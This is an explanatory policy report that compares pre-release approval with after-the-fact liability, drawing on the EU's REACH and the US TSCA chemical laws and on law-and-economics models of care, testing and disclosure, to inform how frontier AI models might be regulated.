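# Approval before release or liability after harm: what REACH and TSCA suggest for frontier AI

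## What are the two regimes, and why compare them through chemicals?

Governments deal with dangerous products in two main ways. Under ex ante approval, a firm may not sell or release a product until an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. Under ex post liability, the firm may sell first, and courts make it compensate the people it harms. Most countries use both, and the mix varies by product. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 and the European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since 2007, provide a long record of how such mixtures work for industrial chemicals. Lawmakers now face the same choice between approval and liability for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

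Medicines are the clearest example of approval. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, then for safety and efficacy in patients. It sends a dossier of test data and risk assessment to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and cannot sell the drug until the regulator agrees. Driving is an example of liability. Nobody approves a journey beforehand, but a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and does $3,000 of damage to someone's property may owe the owner $3,000. Driving also involves some approval, since the state probably tested the driver and inspected the car, and pure cases of either regime are hard to find.

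Liability applies after harm occurs, but much of its purpose is preventive, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. Faure, Visscher and Weber (2021), in *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services*, point out that this effect can work even if nobody sues. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, accordingly treat injury law as partly preventive and partly responsive, and licensing and compulsory pre-release tests as preventive. The regimes differ in when the state acts and who pays first. A firm pays for approval at the outset and usually passes the cost on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss first and must recover it through a legal process that may be slow and expensive.

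### Injury law in brief

A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm, and tort law is the set of rules for remedying that harm. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed its main principles case by case.

Liability after harm usually takes the form of negligence, which makes an injurer liable only if they took less care than the law requires. According to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, a plaintiff (the person suing) must normally prove that the defendant owed them a duty, usually of reasonable care; that the defendant breached it; that the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises; and that the breach caused the injury. Courts readily hear claims for bodily harm and damaged property, but they have been less willing to hear negligence claims where the only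 loss is economic, such as lost revenue.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough for the law to count it, which generally excludes harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The cause is easy to identify when someone is hit by a car, but a plaintiff with cancer has to show that a particular substance caused the disease, rather than smoking, heredity or bad luck, and often which company's product it was. Proving this takes expert witnesses, and since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, federal judges have had to examine experts' qualifications and methods before letting them testify.

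Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The best-known example is products liability, which lets people recover from the commercial seller of a defective product without proving that the seller was careless. One rationale is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the consumer can. The plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the harm.

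A successful plaintiff receives damages. Compensatory damages aim to return plaintiffs to the position they were in before the harm, and may cover pain and suffering as well as bills. Punitive damages are added to punish especially bad conduct. Statutes and the Constitution may limit both. Congress can also replace some or all of state injury law with federal law, which is called preemption, so a regulatory statute can remove liability that would otherwise apply.

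### From no rule to a veto

Rules for releasing a product range from an open market to full approval. In an open market, a firm sells what it likes and only the prospect of lawsuits restrains it. Under a notification rule, the firm must tell an agency what it is about to make, and the agency may step in. Under a registration rule, the firm must file safety information before it makes or imports the product, but it need not wait for anyone to agree that the product is safe. Under full approval, the agency can veto the product before release. Liability can apply under any of these arrangements, including full approval.

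*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation more strictly than people usually do when they talk about an "FDA-style" regime. Under its definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Both the compulsory testing and the veto are necessary. Many rules control entry to a market without meeting this definition. The EU's AI Act, for instance, will require firms to check high-risk AI systems against standards in advance. Other rules compel tests, audits or disclosure but give the agency no power to refuse.

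Each half of this combination strengthens the other. A regulator that can reject a product can also dictate how firms test it, since it needs particular results to make its decision. Firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is likely to set a higher bar for launch than they would set for themselves. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have a lasting reason to behave well toward the agency that will judge their next one. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main cost of the system lies in the experiments, not in the agency's decision. After launch, the regulator can still ask for further trials, change the label or take the product off the market. Carpenter and Ezell also count the tort system and the medical profession among the institutions that govern the use of approved treatments.

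### Why industrial chemicals

Drugs, the usual model in arguments about approval, are an odd guide to products with no fixed purpose. A drug normally reaches the regulator with a named disease and a known group of patients, while an industrial chemical has neither. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared REACH and TSCA in *Chemical Regulation* (2007), shortly after REACH took effect. It reported that American industry uses thousands of chemicals a year to make products such as cleansers, paints, plastics and fuels. The inventory kept by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers TSCA, then held over 82,000 substances. About 62,000 of them were existing chemicals, already on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979.

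A solvent maker may sell to one customer who strips paint, another who cleans metal parts and a third who turns the solvent into something else, and it may never learn about many of the uses. In this report, a "general-purpose" product is one with so many uses, many of them chosen by its buyers, that nobody can list them all before release. Evidence that one use is safe may be little help in judging the next.

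The harm is also often slow to appear and spread across many people. Faure and colleagues, writing about unhealthy but legal products such as tobacco, observe that damage to health often appears many years after the activity that caused it, when victims may be unable to identify a responsible producer or prove what made them ill. If each victim has lost only a little, suing is not worth the trouble, which economists call rational apathy. The chance that an injurer will escape suit is one of four criteria that the economist Steven Shavell proposed in 1984 for choosing between regulation and liability. The others are information, ability to pay and administrative cost.

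Chemical makers also know more than the state about what they produce, in what quantity and for which customers, and they hold whatever test results exist. The agency learns these things mostly when a law makes companies report them. But for many substances nobody has run the tests, and Faure and colleagues note that firms may have little incentive to pay for research that competitors can copy. A chemical law therefore has to get firms both to disclose what they know and to produce knowledge that does not yet exist, and a rule that achieves the first may not achieve the second.

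### Neither law is a pure case

It would be convenient if REACH stood for approval and TSCA for liability. Neither does.

REACH is mostly a registration law. A firm must file a dossier on each substance it makes or imports above a set tonnage, and may then make or import it. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system, does not certify the substance as safe. True approval, which REACH calls authorisation, covers only substances that the EU has listed as of very high concern, for example because scientific evidence points to probable serious effects on health or the environment. A firm that wants to keep using one of these must generally show that it can adequately control the risk. If it can't, it can get permission only if the social and economic advantages of the use outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. European countries' own injury laws apply alongside REACH.

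TSCA is a regulatory statute, and liability for harm comes from state tort law. A firm must send EPA a premanufacture notice before it makes a new chemical, and EPA can restrict or ban both new and existing substances. Drugs and pesticides fall under other federal laws that require approval, so the comparison is not simply between a cautious Europe and a permissive United States.

Each law has roughly half of what Carpenter and Ezell define as approval regulation. REACH registration requires firms to supply data but gives regulators no veto. TSCA's premanufacture notice gives EPA an opportunity to stop a new chemical but does not by itself require the firm to test it.

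The two laws differ most sharply over who must produce the data and whether the firm must show that a product is safe or the agency must show that it is dangerous. GAO compared them on both points. REACH makes companies provide, and in some cases generate, information on the health and environmental effects of new and existing chemicals above specified volumes. TSCA, as it stood in 2007, required companies to submit only the information they already had on a new chemical. To get more, EPA had to issue a formal rule, which required showing that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would involve large-scale production and substantial exposure. REACH also started from the principle that companies must ensure that their chemicals do no harm. Under TSCA, before EPA could restrict an existing chemical, it had to establish a reasonable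 basis for concluding that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk, and then choose the least burdensome remedy that would protect people adequately.

In 2016 Congress narrowed this gap by letting EPA order tests without first writing a rule, dropping the least-burdensome requirement and obliging the agency to reach a finding on every new chemical before manufacture begins. EPA must still make the case against a substance already on sale. The law looks likely to stand for now. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, written after the November 2026 elections, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might renew TSCA's fee provisions but would probably not make more substantive changes.

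Comparing REACH with TSCA therefore mainly means comparing registration with notification, with lawsuits possible alongside both. The comparison is directly relevant to who should have to find out about dangers, but it is relevant to approval before release only through the much smaller set of substances that need authorisation under REACH and, since 2016, through EPA's review of new chemicals under TSCA.

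### The same question about AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Carpenter and Ezell describe such systems as usually expensive to develop, open to misuse as well as good use, and capable of creating risks for whole systems as well as individual users. Buyers decide how to use a model, as they do with a solvent. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a model that can write phishing emails can also write legitimate marketing copy, and that one able to discuss virology in detail could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. Rules applied before release have to be based on predictions of harm, which are difficult to make for a technology with so many uses. Applying rules afterwards lets society learn from what goes wrong, but people get hurt in the meantime.

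Shibu's *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. A fuller account in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, *Hinton最新访谈* ("Hinton's latest interview", 2026), says developers would have to gather evidence of safety and submit it to independent assessment before release, which would move the burden of proof onto them. The White House had already rejected the idea. Its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

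Injury law applies to AI developers whether or not licensing is ever introduced. Writers at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, note that a company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Developers who are negligent in building, storing or releasing a model may therefore already have to pay for the physical harm and property damage it causes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend negligence to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

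## When does economic theory prefer regulation to liability?

Economists usually judge safety law by the sum of the harm that accidents cause and the money spent on preventing them. A firm makes this total too high if it spends nothing on safety or spends heavily to remove a trivial risk. If every firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, each would have a reason to minimize the total without regulation. Economic arguments for regulation therefore start with the reasons why firms often do not pay for all of it.

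*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) sets out the four considerations already mentioned: information, ability to pay, the chance of suit and administrative cost. In this literature, "regulation" usually means a safety standard that a firm must meet to operate, and requiring approval before release goes further than that.

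### Knowledge, money, lawsuits and cost

Firms usually know more than officials about their own operations. This favours liability, which leaves decisions about precautions to the people who understand the risk best. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of someone chopping down a backyard tree. No agency could know how likely the tree is to land on the neighbour's garage.

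Sometimes the agency knows more than the firms. Finding out whether a substance causes cancer may take epidemiologists and other specialists, and an agency can do the research once so that hundreds of small firms don't each have to repeat it. Courts are often worse informed than either. Faure and colleagues point out that under negligence a judge has to decide how much care was enough, usually with less information than the producer had. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court has to establish only the harm and its cause.

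The second consideration, ability to pay, favours regulation whenever a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, because the threat of damages then deters it too little. A firm with $10 million in assets cannot lose more than $10 million, so it has no more reason to prevent a $1 billion accident than a $10 million one. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Large companies can be judgment-proof too, and Faure and colleagues note that some owners deliberately put a risky activity into a separate limited company. Liability insurance reduces the problem. A regulator can check precautions before anything goes wrong, and can impose non-monetary penalties on a firm that cannot pay.

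Regulation also has the advantage where victims are unlikely to sue, as with the slow and scattered harms that chemicals can cause. Few victims are compensated even when they are injured in a hospital that keeps written records. Kessler (2010) describes a study of 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, in which only one in fifteen of those injured by medical negligence received compensation. Five-sixths of the cases that did win compensation showed no evidence of negligence.

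In principle, courts could make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages in the suits that victims do bring. If one victim in fifteen recovers, a firm that pays fifteen times the harm faces the right incentive on average. But the firm must be able to pay that much, and a court that makes mistakes would sometimes impose the multiplied damages on a firm that had done nothing wrong. Money also cannot fully compensate for some harms. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes this point about death and serious injury, and concludes that the best policy for such harms may combine negligence liability with a safety standard.

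Administrative cost, the last consideration, generally favours liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates why with a restaurant deciding whether to install sprinklers. The sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the chance of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm from 4% to 1%. They are worth buying because they reduce expected harm by $3,000. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant pays this for each one, whereas a court applying the negligence rule checks only after a fire. Restaurants install sprinklers to avoid paying $100,000 in damages, so only 1% have fires and checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

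Random inspections narrow the cost gap between regulation and negligence. If the fine for having no sprinklers is also $100,000, the inspector needs to visit only 2% of restaurants, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. Negligence still costs less because skipping the sprinklers raises a restaurant's chance of ending up in court from 1% to 4% but doesn't change its chance of being inspected.

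The example depends on generous assumptions. Shavell supposes that a court can check for sprinklers as cheaply as an inspector can. If every fire led to a lawsuit and each suit cost more than $1,000, random inspection would be cheaper. The example also assumes a $100,000 fine, which is severe for a missing sprinkler system. If the fine were $10,000, the inspector would have to visit a fifth of all restaurants, at an average cost of $100. Liability also works only if the restaurant can pay damages. An owner with only $10,000 would expect to lose $400 by going without sprinklers, and so would not buy them. A regulator who checked every restaurant could still force that owner to buy them, because a $10,000 fine exceeds the price of the system.

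### The model

Shavell's companion paper puts knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of suit into one model. A firm spends *x* on care. An accident would do harm *h*, and it happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as the firm spends more, but by less and less. Society wants to minimise

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care is the point at which one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

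Under liability, the firm considers only what it expects to pay. Let *q* be the chance that a victim sues. The firm then minimises

*x + q·p(x)·min(h, assets)*,

where the last term is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, this is the same as society's problem and the firm chooses the right level of care. Otherwise it takes too little. Even so, firms that could do more harm generally take more care, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

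The regulator in the model knows how harm varies across firms, but not how dangerous any particular firm is. It therefore sets a single standard at the level that would be right for a firm posing the average harm, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability when firms pose similar risks, or when they are unlikely to be sued or lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause. Liability does better when risks differ greatly between firms and most firms expect to pay for the harm they cause.

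An example with three firms shows how regulation and liability can work together. All amounts are in millions of dollars. Let *p(x) = 0.1e^(−x/10)* be the probability of an accident when a firm spends *x* on care. A firm that spends nothing has a 10% chance of an accident, and each extra 10 of spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Victims always sue (*q* = 1). Firm A could do harm of 1,000 and Firm B harm of 100,000, and both could pay. Firm C could do harm of 10,000 but has assets of only 1,000. The ideal spending on care for a firm that could do harm *h* is *10 ln(h/100)*. The table gives each firm's spending on care, with its total social cost in brackets.

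| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Mean social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 23.0 (33.0) | 69.1 (79.1) | 46.1 (56.1) | 56.1 |
| Liability alone | 23.0 (33.0) | 69.1 (79.1) | 23.0 (123.0) | 78.4 |
| One standard alone | 59.1 (59.4) | 59.1 (86.2) | 59.1 (61.8) | 69.1 |
| Standard and liability | 40.1 (41.9) | 69.1 (79.1) | 40.1 (58.3) | 59.7 |

Liability leads A and B to spend the right amount. C, which cannot lose more than 1,000, spends only as much as A, and its expected harm rises from 10 to 100. The best single standard, based on the three firms' average harm of 37,000, requires each to spend 59.1. This corrects C's underspending, but A then spends 36 more than it should, and B spends 10 too little, leaving expected harm of 27.

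When the standard and liability both apply, liability makes B spend 69.1 whatever the regulator does, so the regulator can set the standard for A and C alone. Their average harm is 5,500, and the best standard for them is *10 ln 55*, or 40.1. Without liability, lowering the standard would have reduced care at B, the most dangerous firm. With liability, lowering it saves A a good deal of money and costs little at C. Using both works better because the standard covers C, which cannot pay damages, while liability makes B take more care than the standard requires.

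The advantage disappears if liability has too little effect on B. If victims sued only one time in ten, B would spend only 46.1 to avoid damages, and the best policy would again be the standard of 59.1, with liability adding nothing. In this example, that becomes the best policy when the chance of suit falls to about 18%. The advantage also disappears if B, like C, has assets of only 1,000. If C could pay damages in full, however, liability alone would reach the ideal, and any standard above 23.0 would only add cost.

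In Shavell's example, every firm has the same assets and chance of being sued, and possible harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. Without liability, the best standard requires about $86 of care. Liability alone does better than that standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance, but worse if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the first two cases, combining liability with a lower standard ($70 and $76 respectively) is best. In the third, the best standard is still about $86, and adding liability makes no difference.

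In a second version of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. If the danger is much greater than firms believe, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for harm, and a standard alone may be best. If the danger is smaller than they believe, their overestimate makes up for the weakness of liability, and the best standard can be zero. In both versions somebody already knows the size of the danger, so the model cannot show which system would make firms look for dangers nobody has found.

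Some evidence suggests that combining regulation with liability can be wasteful. Kessler reports research by Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman on a 1988 US programme that sharply reduced the liability of vaccine makers, whose products still needed FDA approval. Vaccine prices fell and safety did not change. This fits Shavell's model, in which the threat of damages may not lead anyone to exceed a standard that is already demanding. But vaccines go through unusually extensive trials, so the finding may not apply to products with lighter rules.

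### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Liability can go wrong even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 1990, study a firm that is subject to negligence but does not know how much care a court will require. The firm minimises

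*C(x) + A(x)R(x)*,

where *C(x)* is the cost of its precautions, *A(x)* is the expected harm and *R(x)* is the chance that a court will later find its precautions inadequate.

Spending a little more on care helps the firm in two ways. It reduces expected harm, but the firm tends to spend too little because it values that reduction only in proportion to its chance of being liable. It also reduces the firm's chance of being found negligent and having to pay for the whole accident. This second effect tends to make the firm spend too much, because it shifts the loss to the victim without any gain to society.

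Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how uncertain the firm is about the standard of care a court will apply. If it knows roughly what the standard will be, a small extra precaution makes liability much less likely, so the firm overspends on precautions. If it has very little idea, a small extra precaution hardly changes the odds of liability, so the firm underspends. It also underspends if it expects courts to be lenient, or if further precautions are very expensive. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as a case where the law is settled, and genetic engineering as one where courts would struggle to say what care was appropriate.

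In their model, a safety standard assures the firm that no court will accept less care than the standard requires. This always raises the firm's spending on care, so it helps if the firm was spending too little and does harm if it was already spending too much. When a standard helps, the best one is lower than the ideal level of care, for much the same reason as in Shavell's model. The firm goes beyond the minimum because a court might require more. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in their comment on the article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treat its main result as a conjecture and complete the argument.

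These results seem to favour regulating new technologies early, while courts have few precedents, but the regulator may be just as uncertain as the court. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the regulator sets and enforces the minimum without error. They acknowledge the objection that if regulators know enough to set a minimum, courts should be able to set the same one, and reply that the existing tort system cannot do so. Courts generally wait for a case, whereas a regulator can announce a rule beforehand.

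### How much of the activity there should be

Harm depends on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of driving. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing to pedestrians they hit, so they have no reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability, they pay for every injury, so they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than its expected harm.

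Liability rules affect how much of a risky service people buy by changing its price. Under negligence, competing taxi firms that take due care are not liable for injuries to pedestrians, so their fares leave out the cost of those injuries and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected cost of the injuries, and demand falls. When the likely victims are the customers, negligence can produce the right amount of business, but only if customers judge the risk correctly. Diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning, for example, eat out too often.

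The same gap appears under a safety standard. In the three-firm example, each firm at its ideal level of care still causes expected harm of $10 million. Strict liability makes the firm pay that $10 million. A standard makes it pay only for the precautions and does nothing to discourage it from running two such plants instead of one. But if victims can also reduce the risk, say by walking less along busy roads, strict liability removes their reason to do so by guaranteeing compensation. Shavell proves that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives.

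Another way to reduce activity is to tax it according to the harm it is expected to cause. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, observes that the state would have to estimate that harm in advance, whereas under liability it only has to measure the harm that occurs. In his model, the state relies fully on liability and uses a tax only to make up for suits that victims never bring.

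Liability can also discourage activity that benefits society. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models firms that keep only part of the benefit of what they do, as a company might when it builds a low-pollution power station, and courts that sometimes mistake a safe design for an unsafe one. Some firms with safe designs then decide not to build. A regulator that examines designs beforehand can lead these firms to build if its approval reduces the damages that a court may later award. Where the wider benefits are large enough, the best policy in the model is to protect approved firms from liability altogether.

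Shavell reaches the opposite conclusion in his 2012 paper. He argues that regulators can never list every sensible precaution, so a firm that meets the rules may still have been careless. For example, a fire code may require sprinklers but not mention paper decorations hung too close to a hot lamp. Shavell is concerned that firms would skip some precautions if compliance protected them from liability, whereas Schwartzstein and Shleifer are concerned that firms would never make some products if it did not.

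### Would courts be enough?

Some economists have argued that good courts leave little for regulators to do. Ronald Coase suggested in 1960 that people affected by one another's behaviour could often settle matters by contract, with injury law covering most of what remained. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, helped to develop this tradition. In *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) illustrates the argument with workplace safety before trying to refute it. In this account, dangerous jobs have to pay more, so employers save money by making them safer. Workers can bargain for precautions, and insurers can insist on them. If either side breaks the agreement, the other can go to court, and as judges build up precedents, fewer disputes need a trial.

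On this view, workplace safety rules should hardly exist, but every rich country has them. The economist George Stigler argued that industries want regulation and shape it to keep out competitors. Shleifer finds this explanation incomplete, because the richest and most democratic countries are also among the most regulated. He argues that regulation spread because courts are slow, expensive and unpredictable. The case for relying on courts assumes that judges can establish facts cheaply, have reason to work hard, understand technical evidence and are impartial, and he thinks each assumption often fails. A study of bounced cheques and evictions in 109 countries found that even these simple cases usually involved cumbersome procedures. Another study found that California appeal courts reached different conclusions about nearly identical arbitration clauses, sometimes because of the size of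 the print.

Posner accepts that judges have some discretion, but expects professional norms and a fairly uniform pool of candidates to keep it within narrow limits. Shleifer replies that a judge can follow every professional norm and still have wide freedom to decide which facts matter. A regulator can reduce that freedom by replacing a vague question about reasonable care with a checklist, such as whether the factory has enough fire exits and whether its workers wear helmets. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) make a historical version of this argument in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, suggesting that the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation in the early twentieth century because wealthy companies could subvert the courts more easily than they could subvert regulators.

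Research on how regulation and litigation perform in practice has given limited support to those who favor courts. According to Kessler, most of the studies that followed the American liability insurance crises of the 1980s questioned how well litigation worked, and several blamed unpredictable state courts. One review concluded that regulation and bad publicity gave firms stronger reasons to make their products safer than litigation did.

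Shleifer acknowledges that regulators have their own failings. They may lack expertise or motivation, and industry has more opportunity to influence them than judges because they deal with the same companies year after year. A study of the rules for starting a business in 85 countries found little evidence that the rules improved efficiency, and some association with corruption. Faure and colleagues add that a few large producers can easily organise a lobby, while the people they harm may be numerous, scattered and unaware of the danger, so standards may be too weak or arrive too late. Faure and colleagues would therefore keep liability as a backstop, even for health risks, where three of Shavell's four considerations favour regulation.

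Shleifer's theory also predicts that regulation should suit harms that recur in much the same form, because writing a rule costs about the same whether it settles ten disputes or ten thousand. Factories, for example, need a similar number of fire exits wherever they are. Courts should suit unusual harms, such as those no rule-writer has seen before, which may arise when thousands of buyers use a product in thousands of ways. This holds only if the victims can trace the cause and the maker can pay. In line with the theory, Shleifer and Casey Mulligan found that more populous countries and American states have more extensive regulation, although large places may differ from small ones in other ways that lead them to regulate more.

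## Which regime makes firms find out about dangers?

When a company develops a new solvent, the company, its customers and the government may all be unaware of its dangers until somebody pays for tests. A bad result can cost the company far more than the test did. A rule that makes firms guard well against known dangers may therefore give them little reason to look for unknown ones.

### Testing under liability

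Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether the prospect of damages leads an injurer to pay for information before deciding how much care to take. Under strict liability, the injurer buys information whenever its benefit to society exceeds its cost, because the injurer pays for the test, the precautions and any harm, and so keeps all the savings from testing. Under negligence, the outcome depends on how courts treat an injurer who did not obtain the information.

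Suppose a solvent has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 million of harm unless the firm spends $15 million on sealed containers, which prevent all the harm. A $2 million test would show for certain whether the solvent is dangerous. Selling the solvent untested and without containers causes expected harm of $10 million. Using containers without testing costs $15 million. Testing first, and buying containers only if the test finds a danger, has an expected cost of $2 million + 0.1 × $15 million = $3.5 million, so society does best if the firm tests.

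Under strict liability the firm faces these same costs, so it tests. It would not test if it expected to pay for less than 35% of the harm, because selling untested would then cost it less than 3.5. A firm with assets of less than 35 would not test either.

Now suppose that courts apply negligence and judge precautions by what the firm knew. A firm that has not tested would have to spend 15 to prevent expected harm of 10, so a court would not call it careless for declining, and it would owe nothing if people fell ill. A firm that tests and finds a danger must spend the 15 or pay damages of 100. Testing therefore costs the firm 3.5 more on average than not testing. The firm would refuse even a free test, since it would have a 10% chance of finding a danger and having to spend 15.

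Courts could remove this advantage by judging the firm by what a test would have shown. A firm that didn't test would then expect to pay 10, as under strict liability, so it would test. Negligence can also lead to too much testing. If the containers prevented only 80 of the 100, a firm that tested and bought them would have taken due care and owe nothing for the remaining 20. It would therefore pay up to 8.5 for a test that saves society only 6.5. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, attribute this general point to Louis Kaplow and Shavell.

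However, to judge a firm by a test it never ran, a court must decide which tests the firm should have run and what they would have found. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, observes that courts cannot include precautions they cannot observe in the standard of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Injurers then skip such precautions under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. Much of a company's research is equally hard for outsiders to see.

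The favourable result for strict liability assumes a test that gives a conclusive answer at a fixed price. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, report later work showing that inefficiencies arise when a test may be inconclusive. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. A firm that does not know whether its solvent is dangerous can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it tests, its premium will be low or high depending on the result, and a cautious firm may prefer the average premium to that gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, with insurance, even free information can have negative value to the firm under both strict liability and negligence. Whether it does depends on how much the firm gains from choosing its precautions better. Insurers usually renew policies every year and can charge more after a bad record, which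 restores part of the incentive.

### Ignorance as a defence

Two legal scholars have argued that toxic-injury law makes these problems worse. Mary Lyndon, in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989), argued that chemical makers have little market incentive to study toxicity, because research is expensive and bad results reduce sales, and that injury law does little to correct this. Wendy Wagner, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), put much of the blame on the rule that plaintiffs must prove causation. A manufacturer that studies the long-term effects of its product may produce the evidence that defeats it in court. If it does no research, its victims may have no evidence. Wagner proposed that manufacturers who had not done basic safety testing should bear the burden of proof on causation.

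The solvent example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that strict liability applies, but that without test results only one victim in ten can prove what made them ill. A firm that doesn't test expects to pay 1 in damages. If it tests and finds a danger, every victim can use its data as proof, so it must spend 15 on containers or pay 100 in damages. Even if the test were free, testing would cost the firm 1.5 on average, so it is better off not testing.

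The law does not always excuse ignorance. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) notes that American drug makers must warn of risks they knew or should have known about. But in cases that led to large damages, such as the Vioxx painkiller case, companies had obtained evidence of harm and failed to report it. It is harder to show that a company should have discovered a risk nobody has studied.

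Firms may also test in secret. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* considers harm that the public cannot know about until some customers have suffered it. Strict liability for such harm gives the seller a reason to test too much in private, so that it can drop or fix a bad product before the public notices. It also gives the seller a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

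### Publishing the results

A government might respond by making firms publish whatever they find, but this can lead firms to find out less. Polinsky and Shavell explain why in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Customers benefit when firms disclose the information they already have, but firms have less reason to acquire information if they cannot keep a bad result quiet.

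Suppose that the solvent harms its buyers, no containers are available and the seller is not liable. Buyers would pay 50 for a solvent they knew to be safe, 40 for an untested one and nothing for one they knew to be dangerous. A test now costs 6, and the solvent passes nine times out of ten. If the firm must publish the result, testing brings in 45 on average, or 39 after the cost of the test, so the firm does better to sell the solvent untested for 40. If the firm may stay silent, it can sell a solvent that fails the test for 40, as long as buyers take silence to mean that nobody has tested. Testing then leaves 43 on average after its cost, so the firm tests. Once buyers treat silence as a bad sign, firms have to test to sell at all.

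More testing is not always worth the cost. In this case the test costs more than the expected loss of 5 that it prevents. But the result might also protect people who use similar solvents from other makers, and the firm that paid for the test gains nothing from that.

Polinsky and Shavell find the same conflict between testing and disclosure when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the conflict disappears, because customers who expect full compensation will pay as much for a risky product as for a safe one, so the firm loses nothing by publishing its test results. This depends on customers being able to prove their claims, and Wagner doubts that they can for toxic products.

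### When a duty to test helps

If the law requires testing, a firm cannot choose ignorance, and making it publish the results no longer discourages it from testing. The results still need to have consequences. In the original solvent example, a firm that must test but faces neither liability nor any restriction spends $2 million on the test, learns of the danger and sells the solvent anyway. Society is worse off than if nobody had tested. If courts also apply negligence, and victims can use the data to prove their case, a firm that finds a danger buys the containers. The table compares the rules, in millions of dollars.

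| Rule | Does the firm test? | Firm's expected cost | Victims' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim can prove the cause | Yes | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Strict liability, one victim in ten can prove the cause | No | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Negligence, no duty to test | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Data requirement alone | Yes | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Data requirement with negligence | Yes | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

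Customers who read the data, or a regulator with power to restrict the product, could replace the courts in the last row.

A data requirement also wastes money on products that are very likely to be safe. With a 1% chance of danger, the test would cost 2 and save only 0.85 on average. A firm under strict liability would skip the test, but a uniform data requirement would force the firm to run it. In this example the test is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 2.4%, so an agency would need a rough estimate of that chance to decide which products to cover.

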